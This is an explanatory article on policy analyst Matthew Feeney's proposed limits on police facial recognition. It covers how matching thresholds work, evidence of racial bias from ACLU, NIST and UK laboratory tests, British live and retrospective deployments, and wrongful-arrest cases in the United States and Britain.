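# Matthew Feeney on police use of facial recognition technology

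## Feeney's work and how police facial recognition operates

Matthew Feeney is a British-American policy analyst who has written about police use of facial recognition since 2016. The software compares a face in an image with stored faces to suggest or confirm who the person is. Feeney would let police use it under strict conditions to investigate crimes and look for missing people, but not to identify people in real time. He opposes a permanent ban on police use, though in 2019 he thought a ban in San Francisco was appropriate for the time being.

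Feeney has two philosophy degrees from the University of Reading and came to police facial recognition through journalism and think tanks. According to his Cato Institute staff biography, *Matthew Feeney*, he was assistant editor of Reason.com, a libertarian magazine's website, before he joined Cato, a Washington think tank that promotes individual liberty and limited government. There he became director of the Project on Emerging Technologies, which covered how new technology affects civil liberties. He then went to the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank. The biography accompanying the podcast episode *Facial recognition or faceless man* gives his title there as head of technology and innovation. On 8 January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that he was in his first week as advocacy manager of Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties campaign group.

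His present post is unclear. He commented as Advocacy Manager in a Big Brother Watch (2026) statement about the British Transport Police on 12 February 2026, when the group was already recruiting for a post with that title. The notice, *Big Brother Watch is looking for a Advocacy Manager*, was on the site of EDRi, a European digital rights network, and had a closing date of 5 February. By June the group's staff page, *Our team*, listed Jack Coulson as Head of Advocacy and did not list Feeney.

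His main texts on facial recognition, in order of date, are these:

- 24 October 2016: *Caution needed in the use of police body cameras*, on the risk that police will run facial recognition over body-camera footage.
- 31 May 2018: the Washington Examiner's *Yes, Amazon is tracking people*, on Amazon's supply of its Rekognition service to police in Florida and Oregon.
- 13 May 2019: a Cato blog post with five conditions for police use, which the Foundation for Economic Education soon republished as FEE's *Should Police Be Able to Use Facial Recognition Technology?* (2019).
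- 8 March 2020: *Facial recognition technology is getting out of control*, on Clearview AI, a company that built a face search engine from billions of images it had copied from websites.
- July 2021: a letter from Feeney to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, repeating most of the 2019 conditions.
- 18 May 2022: the Washington Examiner's *Regulate facial recognition, don't ban it*, on Virginia's decision to lift a ban it had passed a year earlier.
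- October 2025 to February 2026: comments on Britain, among them a BBC debate about cameras in shops, which Big Brother Watch (2025) publicised, and press statements on police deployments.

The 2021 text, often called testimony, was a written submission that Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona put before the subcommittee, as the Cato Institute's *Rep. Andy Biggs (R‑AZ) submits Matthew Feeney's letter to the Committee* shows. The British items are a few sentences each, and Feeney wrote or spoke them for a group with its own campaign position, so the American articles are a better guide to what he himself would permit.

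### How a search works

A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares one face with one stored face. Police usually have the harder task of comparing an image of an unknown person with images of many known people to find out which of them it shows, if any. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives an example in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A woman reported that a stranger had tried to attack her after she got off a bus. Police matched CCTV footage of the man to a custody photograph of him taken 14 years earlier. They arrested him 48 hours later.

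To run a search like that, police first choose an image, which may come from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a doorbell camera or social media. A blurred or badly lit face gives the software less detail to measure. The software measures the main features of the face and converts them into a template, a long list of numbers that the legal scholar Giulia Gentile, in *Does Big Brother Exist?*, calls a "mathematical representation" of those features. The system also holds a template for every photograph in the database, so it can search a large collection quickly by comparing the numbers. British forces search the Police National Database, a shared library of custody photographs.

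Two photographs of the same person almost never produce identical templates, because age, pose and lighting change. The system therefore gives each pair of faces a similarity score rather than a plain yes or no. Some vendors call this score "confidence", and Feeney adopts their term when he asks for a "95 percent identity confidence threshold". The term is misleading, because a score of 95 percent does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the two images show the same person.

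The threshold is the similarity score above which the system reports a possible match. When an officer searches stored images, the system returns a candidate list of the photographs most similar to the one the officer submitted. A system that monitors a street instead sends an alert with the camera image and a single stored image for the officer to compare.

In a search of the Police National Database, a trained operator then looks through the candidates and judges whether any of them is the person in the footage. If the operator thinks so, the result goes to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and weighs the other evidence. The Home Office relies heavily on this human review to protect against mistakes. Review is useful because a candidate list contains the closest faces in the database, and if the attacker at the bus stop had never been in custody, every face on the list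 would have belonged to somebody else. The National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing laboratory, found that the software used with the database returned the correct photograph in 99% of searches at police settings, but that figure covers only searches where the database held a correct photograph.

### What the threshold does

An invented example shows what happens when police move the threshold. Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 1,000 people, ten of whom police are looking for. Compared with their own stored photographs, the ten score 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.58. Six of the other 990 look like somebody police want, and they score 0.83, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62. The remaining 984 score below 0.60 against every photograph in the system.

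| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.60, officers receive 15 alerts, six of which are false matches. Raising the threshold to 0.70 halves the false matches, but one more wanted person goes undetected. At 0.85 there are no false matches, but most of the wanted people pass through the station undetected.

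If the same system runs at the same threshold of 0.60 on a day when none of the ten wanted people takes a train, the six lookalikes still set off six alerts, all false. An officer therefore cannot tell from the score alone how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd and how many photographs the system compares each face with.

Police choose the threshold at which the software reports a match. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use to scan passers-by. According to the Home Office guide, at the settings both forces had chosen, the software had an 89% chance of recognising somebody it was looking for. Its chance of wrongly flagging any one passer-by was at worst 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000 images to compare against. At that rate, a force that scanned 60,000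 people could expect about ten false matches. The laboratory also noted that the software would become less accurate if police changed their settings, so its results are little guide to how the software would perform for a force that picks a different threshold.

### Retrospective, live and operator-initiated use

British police distinguish three uses of facial recognition. In his American articles, Feeney mostly uses two categories, investigation and real-time identification, which do not correspond exactly to the British ones.

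In retrospective facial recognition, the kind of search used in the bus case, officers compare a stored image with a database after an event. Every force in England and Wales uses it, and together they run thousands of searches a month. Feeney would permit such searches, but not as British police now conduct them. In 2016 he called it "foolish to think that it should never play a role" in law enforcement, and proposed that police search only for suspects and crime victims, on reasonable suspicion. Two years later, in the Washington Examiner, he acknowledged that the technology "may well be a valuable investigatory tool". His limits on whose faces a database may hold would exclude much of the custody library, possibly including the 14-year-old photograph in the bus case.

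Live facial recognition scans people's faces as they pass a camera and immediately compares each one with a watchlist, a smaller set of images that police compile for the operation. The camera may sit on a van or a lamppost, and police put up signs to tell the public about it. If the system finds a possible match, an officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The system blurs the faces of people not on the watchlist and immediately deletes their biometric data, and police delete the watchlist when the operation ends. At least 13 forces had used live facial recognition by December 2025. In January 2026 the Home Secretary announced a rollout across England and Wales. Feeney objected to it in a Big Brother Watch (2026) statement. In June, Coulson responded for the group to the Metropolitan Police's plans for more fixed cameras in London.

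Feeney would forbid this use. When he first wrote about it, he was thinking more of American body cameras than of British vans. His 2019 article, in the version from FEE, quotes a former manager of the Las Vegas police body-camera programme, who imagined walking down a street while his camera sent faces away for analysis, and being told that the man he had just passed was wanted for burglary. Feeney answered that police should have facial recognition "as an investigative tool rather than a tool for real-time identification". His 2018 article had already extended the prohibition to dashcams and CCTV, so it applies equally to cameras on vans.

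The two uses also expose different people to scanning. In a retrospective search, most of the innocent people whose faces the software examines are in the database, and Feeney tries to protect them by limiting what it contains. In a live deployment, the software examines everyone who walks past, so a shorter watchlist would reduce the number of people police are looking for but not the number scanned.

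Operator-initiated facial recognition is harder to classify. When someone an officer has reason to speak to cannot or will not give a name, the officer photographs them and uses a phone app to compare the photo with images of known people. The Home Office describes its use on a suspected shoplifter who gave false details and on a drunk man, whom officers took home after the app supplied his name and address. At the end of 2025, South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using such an app. On 20 November 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) responded to news that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling the method in London.

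None of the texts listed above deals with this use under that name. The closest is a passage in the 2018 article about an Oregon sheriff's office that had built a database of at least 300,000 mugshots to search with Amazon's software through a mobile app. Feeney clearly disliked the arrangement, but the ban he called for at the end of the article covered real-time capability in police cameras and did not mention phones. One could argue from his earlier writing that he might accept a phone check, because the officer checks one chosen person rather than scanning a crowd. The reasonable suspicion Feeney required in 2016 could also apply to a search in the street as well as one at a desk.

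His later wording suggests the opposite, because a check that tells an officer within moments who is standing in front of him is real-time identification in any ordinary sense. The 2021 letter also supplies a reason to object to such a check. Feeney wrote there that people can easily conceal a passport or driving licence, and that laws govern when an officer may ask for one, whereas a face is hard to hide and the software needs only a camera. Jasleen Chaggar, a legal officer at Big Brother Watch, made a similar objection to the London trial, saying that the app lets officers identify people even though they generally do not have to identify themselves to police unless they have broken the law.

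Feeney's prohibition therefore probably covers the phone app. He did not discuss a drawback of prohibiting it. In another of the Home Office's examples, police stopped a 15-year-old because they believed he was missing. He refused to say who he was, and officers identified him with the app and took him to safety. Feeney's 2019 conditions would allow the boy's family to put his photograph in the police database, but they include no exception that would let an officer who met him in the street check his face against it.

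## His concerns about errors, racial bias and mass surveillance

In the FEE version of his 2019 article, Feeney made two separate arguments against letting police identify people in real time. The first was that false matches would lead police to stop people who had done nothing wrong, wasting their time and harming relations between police and the public. He also pointed to long-standing concerns that the software makes more of these mistakes with racial minorities.

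Feeney's other argument, about deterrence, would apply even if the software never made a mistake. He asked whether protesters would still gather if they knew that police would be watching with body cameras that could recognise faces with "100 percent" accuracy. He asked the same about people who go to religious gatherings, gun shows, strip clubs and abortion clinics.

### The ACLU test of Amazon's software

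Feeney relied on a test of Amazon's Rekognition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for evidence of mistakes. As Snow (2018) explains in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it with a photograph of every sitting member of Congress, which has 535 seats. In the test, which cost $12.33, the software matched 28 members, about 5%, with mugshots of other people.

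The ACLU had left the threshold at Amazon's default of 80 percent. Connecticut Public's *Facial Recognition Software Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers As Crime Suspects* reports Amazon's objection that 80 percent is good enough for recognising hot dogs or chairs, but that it advises police to use at least 95. Snow replied that Amazon makes no effort to ask customers how they are using the software. Amazon had a point, since a higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false matches, and Snow gave no count at 95 percent. But a police force could have used the default setting just as the ACLU did.

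Feeney reported Amazon's objection, but he wrongly wrote that eleven of the 28 were African-American. Eleven, or 39%, were people of color, including Latino members such as Luis Gutiérrez and Norma Torres. The figure for African-Americans should be six, the number Snow identifies as members of the Congressional Black Caucus.

The test still showed a disparity. The software falsely matched about one in ten of the roughly 107 members of color, who made up about 20% of Congress, and about one in 25 of the other members. Amazon suggested that the mugshots might explain this, because a database with a disproportionate number of people of color contains more potential lookalikes for politicians of color. That could well be part of the explanation, but if the databases that police search are skewed in the same way, their searches could produce the same disparity among innocent people.

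### Error rates by race since 2018

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has since tested hundreds of algorithms for such differences. In 2019 it found that false match rates often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by less than a factor of three.

The most accurate algorithms still falsely match some groups far more often than others. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, the agency set each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 33,000 comparisons between different people produced a false match overall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that, at those thresholds, the ten best algorithms on average falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as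 Eastern Europeans, and women 4.6 times as often as men.

Some writers think developers have nearly closed the gap between racial groups. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?*, a review of a book about Clearview AI, calls the remaining disparities "negligible". Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice his company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between groups.

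NIST's results support this view for some products but not for the industry as a whole. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes one result in which the false match rate was no more than three times that of Eastern European women. In other results, West African women had about 19 times the rate of European women, and East Asian women about 200 times. The make-up of the database cannot explain gaps of that size, because it held only about three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, and fewer West African women than Eastern European women.

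A large ratio does little harm if false matches are rare enough in every group. Tests of British police software show that the false match rate depends on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory used photographs and video of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's software, which police use to search the Police National Database. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the live system that Essex Police use. The table gives the percentage of searches that produced a false match when the person was not among the stored images. The two companies use different scales for their thresholds.

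| Software | Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Cognitec | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Corsight | 45 | 0.12% | 0.71% | 3.52% | 5.02% |
| Corsight | 50 | 0% | 0.20% | 1.71% | 2.67% |
| Corsight | 55 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| Corsight | 63 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Neither product made any false matches at the strictest settings in the table, so there was no racial gap in false matches. Stricter settings also led to more missed matches. Corsight's software recognised 92% of the people it should have recognised at a threshold of 50, but only 83% at 63. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at 55. That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because there were only seven false matches at that setting, and they involved three people, two Black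 and one Asian.

The Corsight percentages are also higher than a typical live deployment would produce, because the laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 images, far larger than those police use. With 1,800 images, it expects about a hundredth as many false matches, or roughly one for every 3,700 Black women scanned at a threshold of 50.

Police have been reluctant to accept a stricter match threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The council and the Home Office would not say what threshold police now use.

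The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) again relies on human review, but also announces a new algorithm that police can run with no significant demographic variation. A separate evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) names Idemia as the maker. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its own software have much less bias than the one police were using. Better software is therefore available, though police would still have to run it at a suitable threshold.

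In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, revealed that Essex Police had paused live facial recognition over possible bias. The force had commissioned a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past its cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. This differs from the problem Feeney described because it concerns wanted people whom the system identifies correctly. If the system misses more white offenders, Black offenders face a higher chance of arrest for the same conduct.

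The study is also relevant to Feeney's worry about innocent people. It produced only six misidentifications, but four were of Black participants, who made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, there would be a 4% chance of four or more of the six being Black. This suggests that race did make a difference, though six cases are too few to show how large any difference is.

Essex Police revised their procedures and resumed deployments. Biometric Update reports 22 deployments since then, with 353,000 attempted matches, 173 alerts and, according to police, no false matches. Thirty of the alerts led to no intervention. Essex Police do not routinely collect data on the ethnicity of people on their watchlists (Essex Police, 2026), which makes it harder to tell whether a difference in alerts between ethnic groups comes from the software or from who is on the watchlist.

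The best-documented harms have come from retrospective searches, which Feeney would permit under conditions. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to misidentification in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood, though police had no corroborating evidence. Wilding and Booth describe a case in Britain where police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after a retrospective search confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Feeney's argument about mistakes therefore applies to retrospective searches as well as to the body cameras he had in mind.

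### Live scanning in Peterborough

Cambridgeshire Police used live facial recognition in Peterborough for six hours on each of two days in May and June 2026. McMillan (2026) reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that the system scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of 579 and 577 people and produced ten alerts, nine of which police confirmed as correct. There were four arrests or other disposals. Police recorded no confirmed false alerts, so it is unclear whether the tenth alert was wrong or nobody established who the person was.

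If it was wrong, the results work out as follows:

- One alert in ten was false, or 10%.
- There was one false match for every 56,534 faces scanned, or about 0.002%.
- Police scanned about 6,280 faces for each confirmed match.

If the tenth alert was correct, there were no false matches. Either way, a passer-by in Peterborough had very little chance of being stopped by mistake.

The share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher elsewhere, even when false matches are just as rare. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The rate of false matches per face was lower than in the worst case for Peterborough, but 100% of alerts were wrong because the system found nobody the police were looking for.

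Where police use a short watchlist and a strict threshold, figures like these largely rebut Feeney's argument about mistakes. The number of people stopped in error would still grow with the number scanned. According to a count McMillan cites, 13 forces had scanned more than 1.7 million faces by May 2026. At one false match per 56,534 faces, that would mean about 30 false matches across the country. Feeney was imagining a much larger system, with cameras on officers throughout the United States. The Peterborough totals also do not show whether the risk was the same for every ethnic group.

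More accurate software would not answer his argument about deterrence. To find nine people, police scanned more than 56,500 faces of people they had not confirmed as wanted. Better software would reduce mistaken stops but not the number of people scanned. It could even strengthen the deterrent, since somebody who wants to attend a protest anonymously has more to fear from a system that reliably recognises faces.

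### The perpetual line-up, Clearview AI and China

Feeney's larger worry is that police will be able to identify almost anyone. In his 2021 letter to Congress, he said lawmakers should be most concerned about the "perpetual lineup", a phrase he took from researchers at Georgetown University. In an ordinary line-up, a witness looks at a suspect among a few other people, but each time police search driving licence photographs, everyone with a licence is in the line-up. According to Georgetown figures he cited in 2019, half of American adults were in a police facial recognition network, and at least 26 states allowed searches of licence and other identity photographs.

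By 2021 he could also cite a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Twenty agencies that together employed about 120,000 law enforcement officers reported using facial recognition, and ten of them used Clearview AI.

Clearview's app lets police identify people who have never given a photograph to the government. In his March 2020 article, Feeney pointed out that even people who avoid social media can be identified, because a friend may post a picture that the company then copies. An officer prone to misconduct could use the app to identify protesters, or journalists who had criticised his department. Clearview's defenders replied that police had used it to identify sexually abused children and to investigate murders. Feeney accepted that the app could help solve crimes, but he compared it with wiretapping and denied that its usefulness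 justified unrestricted use. He called on lawmakers and officials to stop police from using it. Clearview has since grown, and according to the Federation of American Scientists it now claims to have more than 70 billion images.

A database of that size also makes mistakes more likely, but Feeney objects to Clearview because of what an officer could learn from a correct match.

Feeney uses China to show where police use of facial recognition could lead. Chinese authorities use the technology to shame jaywalkers and to help monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. In 2019 he wrote that the difference in the degree of surveillance between China and the United States is due to law and regulation rather than technology. If he is right, Americans need legal limits to protect them because they cannot count on technical ones.

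He is right that the software is available in both countries, but China has built far more of the surrounding system. Reason reports that the Chinese government has deployed over 700 million surveillance cameras, and quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill's judgement that such a system is "not yet fully constructed" in the United States. An American government that dropped its legal restraints would still have to connect cameras, databases and software on a national scale. Moscow's network suggests what a connected system can do. According to the review, an activist there sent her own photographs to a black-market seller with access to the city's cameras, and two weeks later received a report listing 300 sightings of her. The authorities now use the network to identify anti-government protesters.

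### How much of this is prediction

Solid evidence supports much of the surveillance argument. American police can search photographs of very large numbers of law-abiding people, and some governments already use facial recognition against their critics. The claim that American police would come to do the same is a prediction. Feeney supports it in the 2021 letter by pointing to the country's history of mass surveillance, which he says has affected many different communities. This history makes abuse plausible but does not show how likely it is under present law.

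There is less evidence for the claim that people would stay away from protests or places of worship. Feeney posed it as a series of questions and cited no study of how people behave when they know that police are scanning faces. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* quotes a warning in the European Union's AI Act that live scanning may "indirectly dissuade" people from exercising their freedom of assembly. The warning is legislators' judgement about a risk and doesn't indicate how many people would stay at home. A study could compare attendance at similar events with and without announced cameras, although it would be hard to separate the effect of facial recognition from that of a heavy police presence.

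The size of the effect probably also depends on what police do with the scans. Under the British deletion rule, a protester whom police are not looking for should leave no record of having been there. If he knows the rule and trusts police to follow it, he has less reason to stay away than a protester in Moscow. The rule does not reassure people who think they may be on the watchlist, or who expect police to search footage of the protest afterwards.

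## The limits he proposed, one by one

Feeney first set out his five conditions together in May 2019. He called them an "in-progress list" and said in a footnote that he expected to revise them. Parts of the list come from his earlier articles, and he kept adjusting it afterwards.

| Year | Real-time use | Whose faces police may search | Public notice | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No explicit ban | Regular purges, mainly of people with no violent conviction | Not mentioned | None |
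| 2018 | Banned on police cameras | Purges of law-abiding people | Comment period before deployment | None |
| 2019 | Banned | People with outstanding warrants for violent crimes | "Ample time" for comment | 95 percent |
| 2020 | Banned | People with outstanding warrants for violent and other serious crimes | Officials open about planned tools | None |
| 2021 | Not in the list | As in 2020, with regular purges | Ample time, for example six months | 95 percent |
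| 2022 | Banned | Named only, with a reference to 2019 | Named only | Named only |

The table leaves out his demand for open code and training data, which hardly changed between 2019 and 2022.

### No real-time use

Feeney wanted this condition to stop police cameras from identifying everyone who walks past. In the 2018 article, which the Cato Institute also published, he gave another reason, which was that officers with real-time recognition would get into more needless and violent confrontations with the public.

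Feeney never defined "real time", and short delays are a problem for the rule. If an officer films a demonstration and a colleague searches the footage an hour later, the search looks like an investigation, but it threatens the protesters' anonymity almost as much as a live scan would. Feeney's proposed database would protect them, because the search could identify only people who were already wanted or whose families had reported them missing.

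The 2021 letter omits the ban from its list and gives no reason. Taken alone, its four conditions would let police scan a crowd for people with outstanding warrants. The omission does not show that Feeney had changed his mind, since he had called for the ban in March 2020 and put it first when he restated the list in 2022.

Brookings' *What are the proper limits on police use of facial recognition?*, a commentary the Washington think tank published a month after San Francisco's ban, called Feeney's suggestions useful and singled out this condition. It noted that searching after the event also leaves time for a judge to review the search. Montana has since banned "continuous facial surveillance," and the section of its code containing the ban, the Montana Legislature's *Prohibition of continuous facial surveillance* (2025), makes no exception for warrants.

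### A database of wanted people

Under the 2019 condition, the only suspects in the database would be people with outstanding warrants for violent crimes, meaning that a judge has ordered their arrest but police have not yet caught them. Feeney added that police may enter a person's data only if they have probable cause to believe that the person committed a violent crime. Probable cause is the standard of evidence that American law requires for an arrest or a warrant, and it is stricter than reasonable suspicion.

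It is unclear how the two rules fit together. A judge who issues an arrest warrant has found probable cause, so the other rule adds nothing if police need a warrant. Feeney may have meant that police could add someone as soon as they had enough evidence for a warrant. But he wrote that databases should "only" include people with outstanding warrants, and his 2020 article mentions only warrants.

This condition is his answer to the perpetual line-up. Florida police share a system called FACES. It held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a wrongful arrest case. Feeney's rule would require police to delete almost all of them. He made clear in the 2021 letter that he was restricting only the images that police search, so developers could still train software on other people's photographs.

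In 2016 Feeney would have let police keep more people in their facial recognition databases than he would from 2019. He asked for purges of people without a conviction for a violent crime "or who are not subjects of an ongoing investigation". The wording is loose, but he seems to have meant that convicted violent offenders could stay. From 2019 he wanted them removed too unless they had an outstanding warrant, which would remove an obvious group for detectives to check after a robbery. In 2020 he extended the rule to "other serious crimes", without saying which, but he still excluded convicted violent offenders who had no outstanding warrant.

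He made an exception for missing people, including kidnapped children, people with dementia and possible victims of accidents or terrorist attacks. Their relatives or guardians could contribute data and have it promptly removed. Police could then identify a confused man in CCTV footage from a photograph his daughter had supplied. But a violent husband could also report his wife missing after she had fled, and Feeney proposed no check on whether an adult wanted to be found.

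### Warrants and the wiretap comparison

The warrants in Feeney's database rule authorise the arrest of people whose photographs are in the database. An officer could compare any image with those photographs without first getting a warrant from a judge. The 2019 list also omits the reasonable suspicion that Feeney had required for searches in 2016.

Feeney did not ask for a judge's order for each search, though his comparison of Clearview with wiretapping can suggest that he did. In March 2020 he pointed out that police need a judge's order before they can use a wiretap. Such an order authorises a particular interception, so the closest equivalent would be an order for a particular search. In the same article, he proposed the restricted database instead.

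Montana requires a warrant for each search. Under its 2023 law, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces, police investigating a crime must have probable cause to believe that the unidentified person in the image committed, witnessed or was a victim of a serious crime. If somebody is in imminent danger, police may search first and obtain the warrant within 24 hours. To look for a missing person, they need a court order, which a judge can grant if the search is likely to produce relevant information. The Montana Legislature's *Facial Recognition for Government Use* (2025) shows that the warrant section is still in the state's code.

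A judge in Montana can refuse a search that police request without good reason, and Feeney's list includes no such check. But Montana's warrant section does not limit whose photographs police may search, so searches can still include people who have done nothing wrong. Feeney's rule would protect them even from a dishonest officer, because their faces would not be in the database.

A state could both require judicial review and limit who is in the database. Brookings suggested that judges review each use and that the database ideally contain only people with active arrest warrants. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* takes Montana as its model and recommends requiring warrants for most searches of government image databases and limiting use to specific serious crimes and narrowly defined emergencies.

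### Open code and training data

Feeney wanted the source code and datasets behind any system police use to be available to anyone. In the 2021 letter he said worries about racial bias made this particularly urgent.

Secrecy can also harm defendants. The ACLU complaint describes the case of Willie Allen Lynch. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested him in 2015 over $50 worth of crack cocaine after searching FACES with a poor photograph. The algorithm had reported low confidence in the match. Lynch said the match was false, but he could not get enough material before trial to challenge it.

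The source code alone would not have helped Lynch much. Modern facial recognition software depends largely on numerical values it learns in training, which Feeney did not ask companies to publish. A defendant has more use for the candidate list, the scores and the image that police submitted. Montana's law has a separate section on disclosure to criminal defendants, which is closer to what Lynch needed.

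Publishing the training data could also defeat Feeney's purpose. Such datasets contain photographs of large numbers of ordinary people, which strangers could use to build a search engine like Clearview's. Independent testing avoids that danger. NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory both found racial disparities by running software on test photographs, and the public did not need to see the code.

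### Public notice and comment

The requirement for public notice and comment began as a response to secrecy. In 2018 Feeney complained that police in Baltimore had watched the city from the air without telling the mayor, the city council or public defenders. He praised Oakland, which had just passed an ordinance requiring public oversight of police surveillance equipment. The 2019 list requires police to inform the local community and allow ample time for comment before they use facial recognition. The 2021 letter adds that they must explain how the technology works, and gives six months as an example of ample time.

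The weakness is that nobody could stop the police from holding a hearing, listening to six months of objections and then going ahead. Feeney saw the same problem with the ethics board of Axon, a body camera manufacturer. In the 2018 article he called the board "toothless" because it could not veto the company's products.

Another difficulty is that agencies share systems. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES in 2022, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran searches for smaller forces nearby. People in the next town would learn little from a hearing in Jacksonville about how their own police used the results. Virginia partly addresses this problem by requiring each local agency to notify its governing body, post a policy and publish an annual report on its searches.

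### The 95 percent threshold

Feeney would delay police use until forces could "demonstrate" a confidence threshold of at least 95 percent across demographic groups. But a threshold is a setting that an agency can change to 95 in a moment. It doesn't measure how often the software is right at that setting, which is what matters. Each vendor also has its own scale, so a score of 95 may be easier to reach with one product than a score of 80 with another.

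An invented example shows the difference between similarity and accuracy. Police run 1,000 searches for people who are not in their database, with the similarity threshold set at 95. The software correctly returns nothing in 970 searches and returns a photograph in the other 30, so its accuracy in these searches is 97 percent. But all 30 photographs show the wrong person, despite similarity scores of at least 95.

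Feeney may have meant that software should be right at least 95 percent of the time for every group. That rule would be clearer but would allow large disparities. At one setting in the National Physical Laboratory's tests, Cognitec's software falsely matched Asian people about a hundred times as often as white people, yet its false match rate was below 5 percent for both groups.

Virginia wrote a better standard in 2022, when it replaced its ban with rules. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), software must achieve 98% accuracy in relevant NIST tests, with "minimal performance variations across demographics". An outside body therefore measures accuracy, and software with low overall error rates fails if it is much less accurate for one group. The 98% figure is still ambiguous, because the other 2% could be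 missed matches or false matches. The association also acknowledged that NIST had not designed its tests to certify products against a standard.

### A robber with no outstanding warrant

The database rule matters most when police have a picture of an unknown suspect. Suppose a man robs a shop and a CCTV camera records his face clearly, but no judge has issued a warrant for his arrest. Police search a database that follows Feeney's rules. It contains wanted and missing people, so the robber is not in it. The search will probably return nothing if the match threshold is strict, but it may return other people if the threshold is loose.

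The footage may give police probable cause to believe that the man in it committed robbery, but they do not know his name. They could perhaps add the still to the database. If he robbed another shop, the software might then connect the two crimes, though it still would not identify him. Once detectives learn his name another way, they can obtain a warrant and add his photograph, but by then they no longer need the software to identify him.

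The search would work if the robber was wanted for an earlier violent crime. Feeney wrote in the Washington Examiner in 2022 that facial recognition can "identify suspects in violent crimes", but under his rules it could identify only suspects who are already wanted. A Montana detective with a warrant could use the same still to search for the man among people who are not wanted for anything.

In the 2019 version from FEE, Feeney conceded that his requirements might make police use "very rare or perhaps even nonexistent", and said he was willing to accept that result. The concession is honest, but it weakens his later argument that the technology is valuable for solving violent crimes.

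The same problem arises when Brookings cites the identification of Jarrod Ramos as a use that most citizens would accept. Ramos was a murder suspect who would not give his name after police caught him. A database of people with active arrest warrants would have included him only if he was already wanted for something else.

Jane Bambauer, an American law professor, would let police do much more. In *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option* (2021), a paper for the Hoover Institution, she defended using the technology to identify suspects in crime footage and to find people with outstanding warrants. She compared it with other police methods, which also make mistakes and intrude on people. On that view, a rule that prevents a search for the robber can harm innocent people too, if detectives turn to a less reliable method.

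Testimony that Christian Quinn, a retired police major, gave to Virginia legislators in 2022 lends some support to this. He told them that eyewitness identification draws many of the wrong people into investigations. In one case his analysts had cleared a suspect who turned out to have been in custody at the time. Quinn also said that police had used the technology in thousands of cases with no misidentifications. That is hard to verify, because a false lead may never come to light.

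### The Jacksonville arrests

In Jacksonville, police used facial recognition together with eyewitnesses and still arrested innocent people. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, became a suspect after a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. According to the ACLU complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen showing the CCTV footage, and a sergeant at the sheriff's office probably used those photos for the search. The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match".

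The restaurant manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. She had told police that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Number plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The complaint alleges that the investigating officer left all this out of his warrant application. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

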